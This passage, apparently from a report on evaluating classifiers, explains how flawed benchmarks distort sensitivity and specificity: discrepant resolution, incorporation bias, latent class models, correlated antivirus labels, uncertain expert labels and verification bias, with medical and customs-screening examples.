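A developer who distrusts the older method may want to retest the disputed cases with a better one, a practice statisticians call discrepant resolution. The two methods disagree about nine of the 220 people. Retesting those nine is cheap, and it seems fair because the new test may have been right.

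Suppose the developer retests the nine people with a true reference standard. The five flagged only by the new test all have the condition. Of the four flagged only by the older method, one has it and three do not. The developer then corrects the older method's results and leaves the results for the other 211 people unchanged.

| | Benchmark positive after retesting | Benchmark negative after retesting |
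|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 45 | 0 |
| New test negative | 1 | 174 |

Overall agreement has risen from 95.9% to 99.5%. A developer who treated the revised table as the truth would report a sensitivity of 97.8% (45 out of 46) and a specificity of 100%. The true figures are still 86.3% and 99.4%. Both methods missed the same six people. Because the methods agreed, nobody retested these people, and the revised table counts them as healthy.

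Discrepant resolution can only improve the apparent result, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA's guidance calls it "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of a faulty benchmark, and points out that even a coin toss in place of the reference standard would raise agreement. With nine disputed cases, a coin would match the new test four or five times on average, which would bring overall agreement to about 98%.

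The nine retests are still informative, since the new test was right in eight of them. The FDA recommends reporting such results separately and leaving the original table unchanged. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the developer must also retest some of the people on whom the methods agreed. That sample must be fairly large, because 50 people drawn at random from the 171 who tested negative on both methods would include, on average, fewer than two of the six missed cases.

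Rechecking only a classifier's apparent false positives inflates its results in the same way.

### When the classifier helps to decide the truth

Discrepant resolution is a form of incorporation bias, which arises when the result of the test under evaluation helps determine the benchmark. The FDA's definition excludes this by requiring that the reference standard be determined without using the new test's result. The circular sepsis labels in the first section were a different problem, because they depended on one of the classifier's inputs rather than its output.

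The 220 people show how large the effect can be. Suppose the developer counts a person as having the condition if either method is positive. The new test can then never raise a false alarm, because everyone who tests positive on it is counted as having the condition. If the developer instead requires both methods to be positive, the new test can never miss a case.

| Benchmark for the same 220 people | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
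|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| Older method alone | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Older method, with disagreements retested | 97.8% | 100% |
| Positive if either the older method or the new test is positive | 91.8% | 100% |
| Positive only if both are positive | 100% | 97.2% |

The new test's results are identical in every row. Only the choice of benchmark changes its apparent sensitivity, which ranges from 86.3% to 100%.

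In practice the influence is usually less direct. A radiologist who sees the classifier's marks on an X-ray before making a diagnosis may adopt some of them. A hospital may order a second test only for patients the classifier flagged. The FDA treats this as invalid too, because the classifier's result affects how the hospital decides who is ill. A customs officer who knows a traveller scored 95 may write "evasive" in the notes, and a later study may use those notes to confirm the score.

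The remedy is to hide the classifier's output from everyone who contributes to the benchmark. This is easy when a team tests a tool on old scans, but harder once the tool is in daily use and its alerts are part of the patient's record. The validator can use records from before the tool was installed, or run the tool for a few months without showing its output to staff.

### Constructing a standard

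When no accepted standard exists, the FDA suggests that an expert panel draw up clinical criteria, or a rule that combines several tests with other information about the patient. The experts should do this independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Otherwise they might, even unintentionally, choose the criteria that suit the test best. The developer must also describe this standard in the test's label, because "90% sensitivity" means little without that description.

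A tissue or laboratory result is usually the most convincing evidence, because it comes from something other than the image or record the classifier uses. But a biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and a pathologist has to interpret the sample. Doctors also take tissue mainly from patients who already look ill, so a study that includes only biopsied patients leaves out most of the people the classifier would clear.

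Follow-up fills part of this gap, since a patient who stays well for a year probably did not have an aggressive cancer at the start. But new disease can appear during the delay, and treatment can remove the old. The makers of the breast ultrasound tool in the radiology study used pathology for some women and a physician's diagnosis after a year for others. This is a sensible way to include people who should not have a biopsy, but it means the evidence for the "healthy" label is weaker than the evidence for the "cancer" label.

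When no single test is good enough, several can be combined by a fixed rule into a composite standard. The FDA gives the example of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that laboratories identify by combining culture, examination of tissue and a test for an enzyme. Changing the rule can matter as much as changing a test. For example, two tests might each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, with unrelated errors, and be given to 10,000 people of whom 100 have the condition. If one positive result is enough, the composite finds 96 of the 100 but also labels about 965 healthy people as ill. If both must be positive, it finds only 64 but mislabels about 25. When a condition is rare, as most security threats are, most positives from a composite that requires only one positive test will be false alarms.

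Expert panels are the most common choice for images, and they reduce careless mistakes. If each of three radiologists independently notices 80% of collapsed lungs, a majority vote will catch about 90%. But the radiologists' errors are independent only if they have different causes. If 10% of collapses don't show on an X-ray, a panel that sees only X-rays will miss them however many members it has, and a classifier that also misses them will be scored as correct. Adding members to the panel therefore helps less than giving it evidence that the classifier lacks, such as a later CT scan or the patient's subsequent treatment. Comparing the classifier with a panel that sees only the same images measures whether it reads them as experts do. Unless the panel's verdicts are known to match patients' actual conditions, "agreement with a panel" describes the result better than "sensitivity".

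### Which security tasks have a standard

The FDA wrote its guidance for medical tests, but the four options also apply to security. The choice among them depends on whether anything can establish the truth about a case without relying on the score or an officer's impression.

| Task | What can settle a case | What a validator may report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding knives in bags packed for a test | The packing list | Sensitivity and specificity for items packed that way |
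| Finding knives in passengers' bags | A thorough hand search | Corrected sensitivity and specificity, if staff also search some cleared bags at random |
| Spotting forged passports | Laboratory examination of the document | The same, if the laboratory also examines some accepted passports |
| Matching travellers to a watchlist | Fingerprints or other proof of identity | Accuracy of the matching, but not of the list |
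| Detecting malicious software | Expert analysis under written criteria | Sensitivity and specificity under those criteria |
| Identifying "suspicious behaviour" | Nothing beyond observers' judgement | Agreement with observers |
| Identifying a "high-risk traveller" | Nothing, until someone names an outcome | Agreement with officers |

Screeners can check whether a bag contains a prohibited item by opening it, although a hurried search can miss a blade sewn into a lining. The watchlist category contains two claims with different standards. Fingerprints can prove that a traveller is the person on the list, if the agency holds that person's prints, but they cannot show that the person belongs on it.

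"Suspicious behaviour" has no sound standard to compare a classifier with. Two officers may agree that a passenger looks nervous because they took the same course, and a classifier trained on their reports may agree with both. An agency could ask volunteers to carry a fake bomb through a terminal and see whether the classifier picks them out. It would then have a sound standard, but the target condition would be carrying a fake bomb. The agency would still have to argue that real attackers behave like volunteers who know they are safe.

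The category "high-risk traveller" is easier to test, because the agency can replace it with an outcome such as carrying undeclared goods. One search cannot show whether a traveller's score was right, but the agency can check whether about 5 in every 100 travellers with a score of 5% are carrying such goods. To do so, it must search travellers at every score level, including those it would normally let through without a search.

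The audit of US cargo screening used "proxy positives" to try to construct a standard where no real cases existed. The FDA's criteria require such a standard to be defined independently of the system under test. If the scoring rules give weight to the same warning signs that define a proxy positive, its high score is partly a result of the definition and is weaker evidence that the rules work.

### What developers should disclose

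A reader can judge a benchmark only if the developer describes it. Medical journals have had a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, called STARD, since 2003. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, evaluations found that reports became more complete in the years after STARD appeared. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

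Under the *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and justify the choice if there were alternatives. They should say who annotated the data, how experienced the annotators were, and whether they worked during patient care or afterwards. The checklist also covers the main dangers described above. Researchers must state whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the classifier's results, how they handled unclear or missing results, and how much time and treatment came between the two tests. They should also publish the full table of the classifier's results against the standard, so that readers can redo the arithmetic.

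A reporting checklist cannot make a weak standard stronger, and researchers may leave parts of the checklist blank. In the checklist for one study of acoustic recordings, the entries for intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and fairness are blank.

For products on the US market, the more important document may be the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 7, 2025). It recommends that companies explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did when it gave an unclear result or none. If clinicians supplied the standard, the company should say how many there were, what qualifications they had, what information and grading instructions they received, what they were prevented from seeing, and how it settled disagreements. The company should also measure how much the clinicians differed from each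 other or from their own earlier readings, and say whether that variation is normal for the task.

The draft is less demanding about circularity. The FDA wants test data to come from different clinical sites than the development data, and wants companies to keep the test data away from the people building the model. But it allows a company to use the same reference standard for training and testing. A company could therefore follow every recommendation and still miss an error that its training and test labels share.

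The FDA has also been slow to finish the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list" of documents to finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it up to its top priorities on October 1, 2026, for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. It was still a draft in early December 2026. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, which companies may depart from if they can meet the law's requirements in another way.

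## Estimating accuracy when the benchmark itself makes errors

Even a fully described benchmark can contain wrong answers. Percent agreement is then the safe measure to report, but a hospital still wants to know how many patients the classifier will miss. Statisticians can estimate this from imperfect answers in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption about how often the classifier and the benchmark make the same mistakes.

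### When the errors are unrelated

Let p be the share of people with the target condition, Se and Sp the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeB and SpB those of the benchmark. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent. Among people with the condition, the classifier is then just as likely to flag those the benchmark missed as those it found, and the same holds for false alarms among people without it. A comparison with the benchmark will, on average, give these results:

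Apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × SeB + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpB)] / [p × SeB + (1 − p)(1 − SpB)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × SpB + p(1 − Se)(1 − SeB)] / [(1 − p) × SpB + p(1 − SeB)]

The denominators are the shares of people the benchmark labels positive and negative. Suppose 10% of 10,000 people have the condition, the classifier is 90% sensitive and 95% specific, and the benchmark is 80% sensitive and 98% specific.

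| | With the condition | Without it | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark positive | 800 | 180 | 720 + 9 = 729 |
| Benchmark negative | 200 | 8,820 | 180 + 441 = 621 |

The classifier flags 729 of the benchmark's 980 positives and clears 8,399 of its 9,020 negatives, so its apparent sensitivity is 74.4% and its apparent specificity is 93.1%. Both figures are too low because the comparison counts the benchmark's errors against the classifier. The apparent false alarms include 180 people whom the classifier correctly flagged but the benchmark missed, and the apparent misses include 171 people whom it correctly cleared but the benchmark wrongly called positive. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* describes the same effect in mental health, where every diagnostic standard makes some errors and new tests typically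 look less accurate than they are.

If the validator knows the benchmark's error rates, simple algebra can correct for them. The benchmark flags 80% of people with the condition and 2% of the rest. It flagged 980 of the 10,000 people, and subtracting 2% of 10,000 leaves 780, which is 78% of those with the condition. The classifier flagged 1,350 people, and the benchmark also flagged 729 of them. Subtracting 2% of 1,350 from 729 leaves 702, which is 78% of the people the classifier correctly flagged. Dividing 702 by 780 gives the classifier's true sensitivity, 90%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles and found seven correction methods that start from known error rates.

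### When the classifier has learned the benchmark's mistakes

A classifier that copies this benchmark exactly, like the one that reproduced the baggage inspectors' judgements, appears to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, but its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 98%, the same as the benchmark's.

Benchmark errors can bias a classifier's apparent accuracy in either direction. A case the benchmark gets wrong lowers the apparent accuracy if the classifier gets it right, and raises it if the classifier makes the same mistake. If the classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels, its errors will usually be neither independent of the benchmark's errors nor exact copies of them, so the validator may not know whether its apparent accuracy is too low or too high.

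The correction does not solve this. For the exact copy it gives a sensitivity of 123%, which is impossible, so the validator can at least tell that something is wrong. With partial copying, the validator has no such clue. Suppose the classifier flags 720 of the 800 cases that the benchmark found, as before, but only 60 of the 200 that it missed. If 561 of the classifier's other flags are false alarms, every total the validator can see is the same as in the table. The correction still gives 90%, but the true sensitivity is 78%.

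A validator who knows the benchmark's accuracy can therefore do a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under different assumptions about the missed cases. In this example, the classifier's true sensitivity is 90% if it finds 90% of the cases the benchmark missed, 84% if it finds 60% of them, and 72% if it finds none. Without any assumption about shared errors, the same totals allow any sensitivity from 55% to 93%. That range may be too wide to help a hospital, but it shows how much the 90% estimate depends on assuming that the classifier and the benchmark make errors independently.

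### Treating the truth as unseen

Often nobody knows the benchmark's error rates either. A latent class model treats each person's true state as an unseen (latent) variable and estimates the accuracy of every test at once, including the benchmark. It does so by finding the error rates and prevalence that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. For two tests with independent errors, the probability that both are positive is

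p × Se1 × Se2 + (1 − p)(1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

and similar expressions give the other three combinations. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the data supply only three free proportions. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), and many different sets of values would fit equally well.

The statisticians Hui and Walter got round this by giving the same two tests to two populations. A second population supplies three more free proportions but adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six free proportions for six unknowns. In the table below, the classifier and benchmark from the earlier example test 10,000 people in a screening programme, where 10% have the condition, and 10,000 in a clinic, where 40% do.

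| Classifier | Benchmark | Screening programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 729 | 2,886 |
| Positive | Negative | 621 | 1,014 |
| Negative | Positive | 251 | 434 |
| Negative | Negative | 8,399 | 5,666 |

The model estimates the prevalence in both places and the true accuracy of both tests from these eight counts alone. A second solution, with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, fits equally well, but analysts rule it out because it would make both tests worse than guessing.

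*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions behind the design. Prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true state. A difference in prevalence is easy to arrange, but equal accuracy is doubtful when one population comes from a clinic, because its patients may be sicker and their disease easier to detect. An airport comparing a scanner with a hand search on two routes would have a similar problem if smugglers on one route hid things better.

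Training on the benchmark's labels breaks the third assumption. If the classifier copies the benchmark exactly, the two tests never disagree, and the model fits the data perfectly with both tests 100% accurate and prevalences of 9.8% and 33.2%. The design uses all six proportions to estimate its six unknowns, so none are left to check the assumptions.

### Adding a test that works differently

More tests or populations can provide the evidence needed to estimate accuracy. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, Hui and Walter showed that R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Two tests need two populations, but three tests need only one, since they supply seven proportions for seven unknowns. Walter (2021), in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, calls this a "Rule of Three" and extends it to three repeated readings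 with the same test. But three readings of the same X-ray can satisfy the rule and still contain the same mistakes, so a CT scan would be a better third test for the X-ray tool.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, analyse five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 adults with fever in a Thai hospital. One test was a culture, which grows the bacterium, and the other four were blood tests for an immune response. The four blood tests are likely to go wrong in the same patients, so the model links them. It includes an unobserved value for each patient, which might reflect how severe the disease is, and which raises or lowers the sensitivity of all four blood tests together. A similar term allows for shared false positives among patients without the infection.

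In simulations modelled on this case, estimates were biased when the analysis wrongly assumed that the tests were independent. Treating the culture as perfect made the specificity of the blood tests look at least 10% too low. Including links between tests when they weren't needed reduced precision only slightly, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including them even when researchers are unsure. That is good advice for a classifier and its label source, but each link adds an unknown. Three tests in one population give just enough observed proportions to estimate the unknowns without links, so the validator would also need a fourth test, a second population or outside information about some of the error rates.

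### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Analysts often start with a model that assumes the tests' errors are independent, check how well it fits, and add links between tests where the fit is poor. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this practice on 504,000 simulated data sets. Each data set had four tests, of which tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same ill people. Okkaoglu et al. fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence, then applied three standard checks that compare the observed results with the model's predictions.

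The best of these checks detected a problem with the model in 74% of the data sets and missed it in the rest. It was much worse at finding the cause. It identified the linked pair, tests 1 and 2, only 12% of the time, and wrongly pointed to tests 3 and 4 in 65% of the data sets. An analyst who relied on it would often have added a link between the wrong tests.

One of their examples shows why. When every test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, two unlinked tests agree on 82% of people. The link between tests 1 and 2 raises their agreement to 87%. The model has no term for a link, so it accounts for the extra agreement by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. This brings its prediction for that pair to 86%, close to the observed 87%. But it also lowers the prediction for tests 3 and 4 to 79%, so the misfit appears between the two tests that have no link.

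Across all the simulations, the model's estimates of the linked tests' sensitivity were too high by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 or more in the worst few per cent of data sets. The model's 95% intervals became less reliable with more data, because they narrowed around the wrong value. With 5,000 people in each data set, they contained the true sensitivity only about 5% of the time.

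The exception was when tests 3 and 4 were 90% sensitive and specific and the linked tests only 60%. The estimates were then unbiased on average, and the check always identified the right pair. Extra tests can therefore reveal a link between two tests, but they may have to be considerably more accurate than those two. A validator who has tests that accurate might do better to use one of them as the benchmark.

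Okkaoglu and colleagues say that analysts should ideally decide which tests to link based on how the tests work. Validators of trained classifiers are well placed to do this, because the label record shows whose judgements the classifier learned from. They must still choose the form of the link, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different links all fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Validators should therefore report the estimates from several plausible models, not just the best-fitting one.

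The method still has official support despite these difficulties. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a pig disease, notes that the world animal health body recommends latent class models for validating tests, but warns that the estimates depend on the model chosen.

### Estimating each labeller's errors from disagreement

The same idea works when the "tests" are people. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several labellers when none of the right answers are known. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and measures each labeller's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing. When there are more than two categories,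 it estimates how often each labeller mistakes each category for each of the others.

Suppose the method has estimated that 10% of patients have a collapsed lung and that radiologist A is 95% sensitive and 99% specific, while B and C are each 60% sensitive and 90% specific. If only A reports a collapse, a majority vote would label the X-ray "absent". But the probability of a collapse together with these three reports is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0152, and the probability of no collapse together with the same reports is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073, so the chance that the lung has collapsed is about 68%.

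This improves on a vote when labellers differ in skill and make unrelated mistakes. When their mistakes are related, it fails in the same way as the other latent class models. If B and C copy each other, their constant agreement will make them look reliable and make A look error-prone.

### Antivirus labels that depend on one another

Researchers who take malware labels from VirusTotal often call a file malicious if enough of its antivirus engines flag it, but the engines' results are not always independent. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, traces many of their agreements to common ownership, copied results and companies licensing their engines to others. In its data, 11 products used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. One mistake by that engine could therefore be enough to reach a cut-off of ten detections, like the one in Arp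 and colleagues' experiment.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, measured the dependence between engines and tracked how labels change. They took 14,423 files that were new to VirusTotal in August 2018 and rescanned them daily with 65 engines for more than a year. Some groups of engines were strongly correlated, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an earlier model for combining the engines' verdicts had assumed they were independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes work that found five groups of correlated engines, based on which engines changed their verdicts at about the same time.

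The verdicts were also unstable. More than half of all changes reversed the next day. From day 50 to the end of the study, only 9.4% of files kept the same verdict from every engine. Engine updates caused most of the changes, but in 15% of changes the same version of an engine, with the same update date, produced two different verdicts on the same file. Yet 104 of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed had used a single day's results, and 50 had counted a file as malicious if just one engine flagged it.

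A cut-off based on several engines makes labels steadier, because one engine changing its verdict rarely alters the total by much. But the total also depends on the set of engines VirusTotal includes, which changes. *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, concludes that these changes make any fixed cut-off unsustainable.

To test whether the labels were correct and not just stable, Zhu and colleagues disguised four known ransomware programs to produce 120 new files, and ran each one to confirm that it still did harm. They also collected 236 harmless files, 80 of them disguised with the same tools. With ordinary harmless files, a cut-off of between 2 and 15 engines worked well. With disguised ones, it was hard to get a positive predictive value above 90% without losing half the sensitivity, because some engines seemed to react to the disguise itself. Four ransomware programs are a narrow sample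 of malware, so the exact cut-offs may not apply elsewhere. The method should still be usable, because the researchers knew what each file did without relying on the engines.

A validator who has to use antivirus labels can count related products as one vote, record each label's date and the engines that produced it, and scan each file on three consecutive days to filter out label changes that last only one day. None of these steps replaces a set of independently examined files.

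### When experts disagree about the answer

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each case has one right answer and that disagreement comes from error. But experts sometimes disagree because the available evidence does not settle the matter. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a Google dataset of skin photographs, in which dermatologists had ranked the most likely of 419 conditions for each case. Earlier evaluations gave each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and treated the condition with the highest total as the right answer.

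In one case, six dermatologists considered both hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Under the weighting rule, hemangioma scores about 2.8 and melanoma about 2.3, so the benchmark labels the case hemangioma and omits melanoma. A classifier whose top three suggestions include hemangioma but not melanoma then counts as fully correct.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with 1,000 random draws, each assigning a probability to every condition based on the dermatologists' rankings. The less they assumed the dermatologists could be trusted, the further the draws could stray from the rankings. For each draw, they took the most likely condition as the answer and checked whether it was among the classifier's top three. In the case above, under one of their two statistical models, the classifier that left out melanoma was right in 70%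 of draws, while another that listed both conditions was right in all 1,000.

They applied this to four classifiers. In at least a quarter of the cases, the most likely condition varied substantially from draw to draw. Accuracy was typically higher when measured against the single labels than when averaged over the draws, and it could differ by up to 4% between the best and worst draws at a medium level of trust. When they checked whether a classifier's top two or three conditions matched the dermatologists' top two or three, accuracy fell much further and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear, so a developer who reports "accuracy on high-risk cases" may not know which cases are high-risk.

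A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023), found a similar effect in classifiers that give a set of possible diagnoses, which should contain the right one a stated share of the time. It reports that sets designed to contain the right diagnosis 72% of the time fell short by 10% on average when developers had tuned them on collapsed labels.

Here, "overstated" means overstated relative to a wider range of dermatologists' opinions. Stutz and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with biopsies, so they did not measure how often the classifiers were wrong about patients. They also chose the level of trust themselves because they could not estimate it reliably, and their model treats the dermatologists' rankings as independent. But two dermatologists who reviewed the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to unclear images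 and missing information, so more opinions on the same photographs would not settle those cases.

### Comparing models with doctors under uncertain labels

Uncertain labels also make it hard to tell whether a classifier is as good as a doctor. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a biased coin. If five radiologists split three to two about an X-ray, another similar radiologist has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, compared with 50% for someone guessing at random. Even an expert has almost no chance of scoring 80% on 100 such X-rays, and a test made up of them can barely separate experts from guessers.

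They checked this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, comparing general-purpose AI models with three other radiologists. The table gives some of their results for Google's Gemini 3, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The number of positives follows from the shares they report.

| Finding and agreement among the five | X-rays | Positive by majority | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 |
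|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, all cases | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Enlarged heart, split three to two | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart, unanimous | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Medical devices, all cases | 500 | 261 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Medical devices, split three to two | 50 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Medical devices, unanimous | 345 | 158 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

For an enlarged heart, the model seems to match the radiologists overall but falls far behind when all five agree. This is the paper's most striking result, but it rests on only six positive X-rays. In plain accuracy, the gap is nearly the same, at 6 percentage points overall and 7 in the unanimous cases. The result for medical devices is much firmer. The model trailed by 0.22 on the unanimous X-rays and was slightly ahead on the disputed ones, although the overall score for devices already showed a clear gap.

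Elangovan and colleagues report a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammogram readings, where a screening model was less accurate than a simulated doctor by 25 percentage points in disputed cases and 42 in agreed ones. They had no additional doctor to compare the model with, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels that had produced the benchmark. This simulated doctor was bound to score 100% when all the labels agreed, so the comparison is circular and adds little to the X-ray results.

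They advise collecting several labels for each case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives. The advice is sound even though some of the evidence is thin, and it applies equally to customs officers or baggage inspectors. It matters most when a developer can choose the cases. For instance, *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists on 78 cases. The researchers started with 318 but kept only those with separate diagnoses from three dermatologists. The dermatologists had been less confident about the cases kept than about the 240 left out, so a small difference between a model and a dermatologist on them would be weak evidence that the two are equally good.

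Unanimous cases are better for comparing a model with doctors, but they are not a reference standard, because all five radiologists judged each case from the same X-ray.

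## Finding the cases the classifier missed

The estimates in the last section all used people who had taken both tests. In daily use, most people take only the first. A flagged traveller is searched and a flagged patient has a biopsy, but the people the classifier clears go home. An organisation therefore soon learns about its false alarms but may never learn about its misses.

Selective checking means establishing the truth mainly for cases that a classifier or a person has already flagged. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this bias in 54% of them.

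### How much selective checking can hide

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 people and flags 1,000. Staff check everyone it flagged and 2,000 people chosen at random from the 99,000 it cleared.

| | People | Checked | Target condition found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cleared | 99,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

Staff checked only one in 49.5 of the people cleared, so the two misses they found represent about 99. The classifier therefore flagged 100 of about 199 people with the condition, a sensitivity of about 50%. A validator who pools the checked cases without adjusting for this sampling will count only 102 people with the condition and report a sensitivity of 98%. Pooling also puts specificity at 69% instead of 99.1%, because it leaves out most of the people the classifier correctly cleared.

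The 50% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two misses. The usual 95% interval for such a small count puts the true number of misses anywhere from about 12 to 360, so the sensitivity could be between 22% and 89%. If staff had checked 20,000 cleared people and found 20 misses, the sensitivity range would narrow to roughly 40% to 62%.

Random checks of cleared people can find no misses even when the classifier has missed many cases. If a share p of the cleared people have the condition, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the "rule of three": after n random checks with no misses, p could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 2,000 checks that is 0.15%, or about 150 misses among the 99,000 people cleared, and the classifier's sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

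### The general correction and its assumption

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let F be the number of people flagged and C the number cleared. Let f be the share of checked flagged people who have the condition, and c the same share among the checked cleared people. Then:

Corrected sensitivity = F × f / (F × f + C × c)

Corrected specificity = C × (1 − c) / [C × (1 − c) + F × (1 − f)]

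The method also works when staff check only some of the flagged cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The correction scales the cancer counts up to the full groups, from 50 to about 67 for abnormal scans and from 5 to 50 for normal ones, which gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. With real data on a needle test for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

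The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are as likely to have the condition as those who weren't. This holds when people are chosen at random but usually fails when a doctor chooses them, since a patient who has a biopsy despite a normal scan probably had a lump or some other worrying sign. The 5 cancers in 40 biopsies would then overstate the rate among the other 360 patients, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. The 1,900 CT scans in the chest X-ray example have the same problem. If the records show why each person was checked, the validator can apply the correction separately within groups, such as patients on the same ward with similar symptoms, but this can't adjust for unrecorded reasons.

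The correction also needs checks on at least some people who tested negative. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening*, applied it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had three screening tests and were offered a biopsy if any was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had marked something on his scan. The correction therefore extends one man's result to 220 others. They found that it barely changed the estimates of sensitivity, but with only one biopsy in that group, this is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers. They repeat the standard advice to give the reference standard to a random share of people who test negative.

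Even when the assumption holds, the corrected estimate can depend heavily on a handful of missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. A published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and they calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the reference standard, mostly those with high scores. The test's true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study that gave everyone the reference standard could have matched that precision with about 100 people.

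### Four sources of evidence about cleared cases

The FDA's guidance does not require validators to check every case, but it leaves open how they should learn about people nobody had a reason to check. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | Cost | Ethical difficulty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of cleared cases | Many checks for each miss found | Searches or procedures without suspicion | The choice must be random and the check thorough |
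| Planted test items | Moderate for live tests, low for inserted images | Staff are deceived | Covers only what someone thought to plant |
| Later outcomes | Little extra work, but months or years of waiting | Missed patients go untreated in the meantime | Some misses never come to light |
| Differences between decision makers | Analysis of existing records | Little that is new | Usually gives a range, not a figure |

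### Random checks at borders

In 1995, the US Customs Service started a programme called COMPEX, which randomly selected about 12,000 travellers a year for full inspection at each large airport and land crossing. It compared the results with those of ordinary targeted inspections. According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), the agency estimated that in fiscal year 2000 it had caught 15.3% of serious violations at land borders and 20.4% at airports. Targeted inspections were nonetheless 12.6 times more effective than random ones at land borders, and 15.6 times at airports. These figures are compatible because officers inspected so few people. If they search 1% of travellers and find violations at 15 times the average rate, they still catch only 15% of all violations. An agency that looked only at its targeted inspections would not know it had missed the other 85%.

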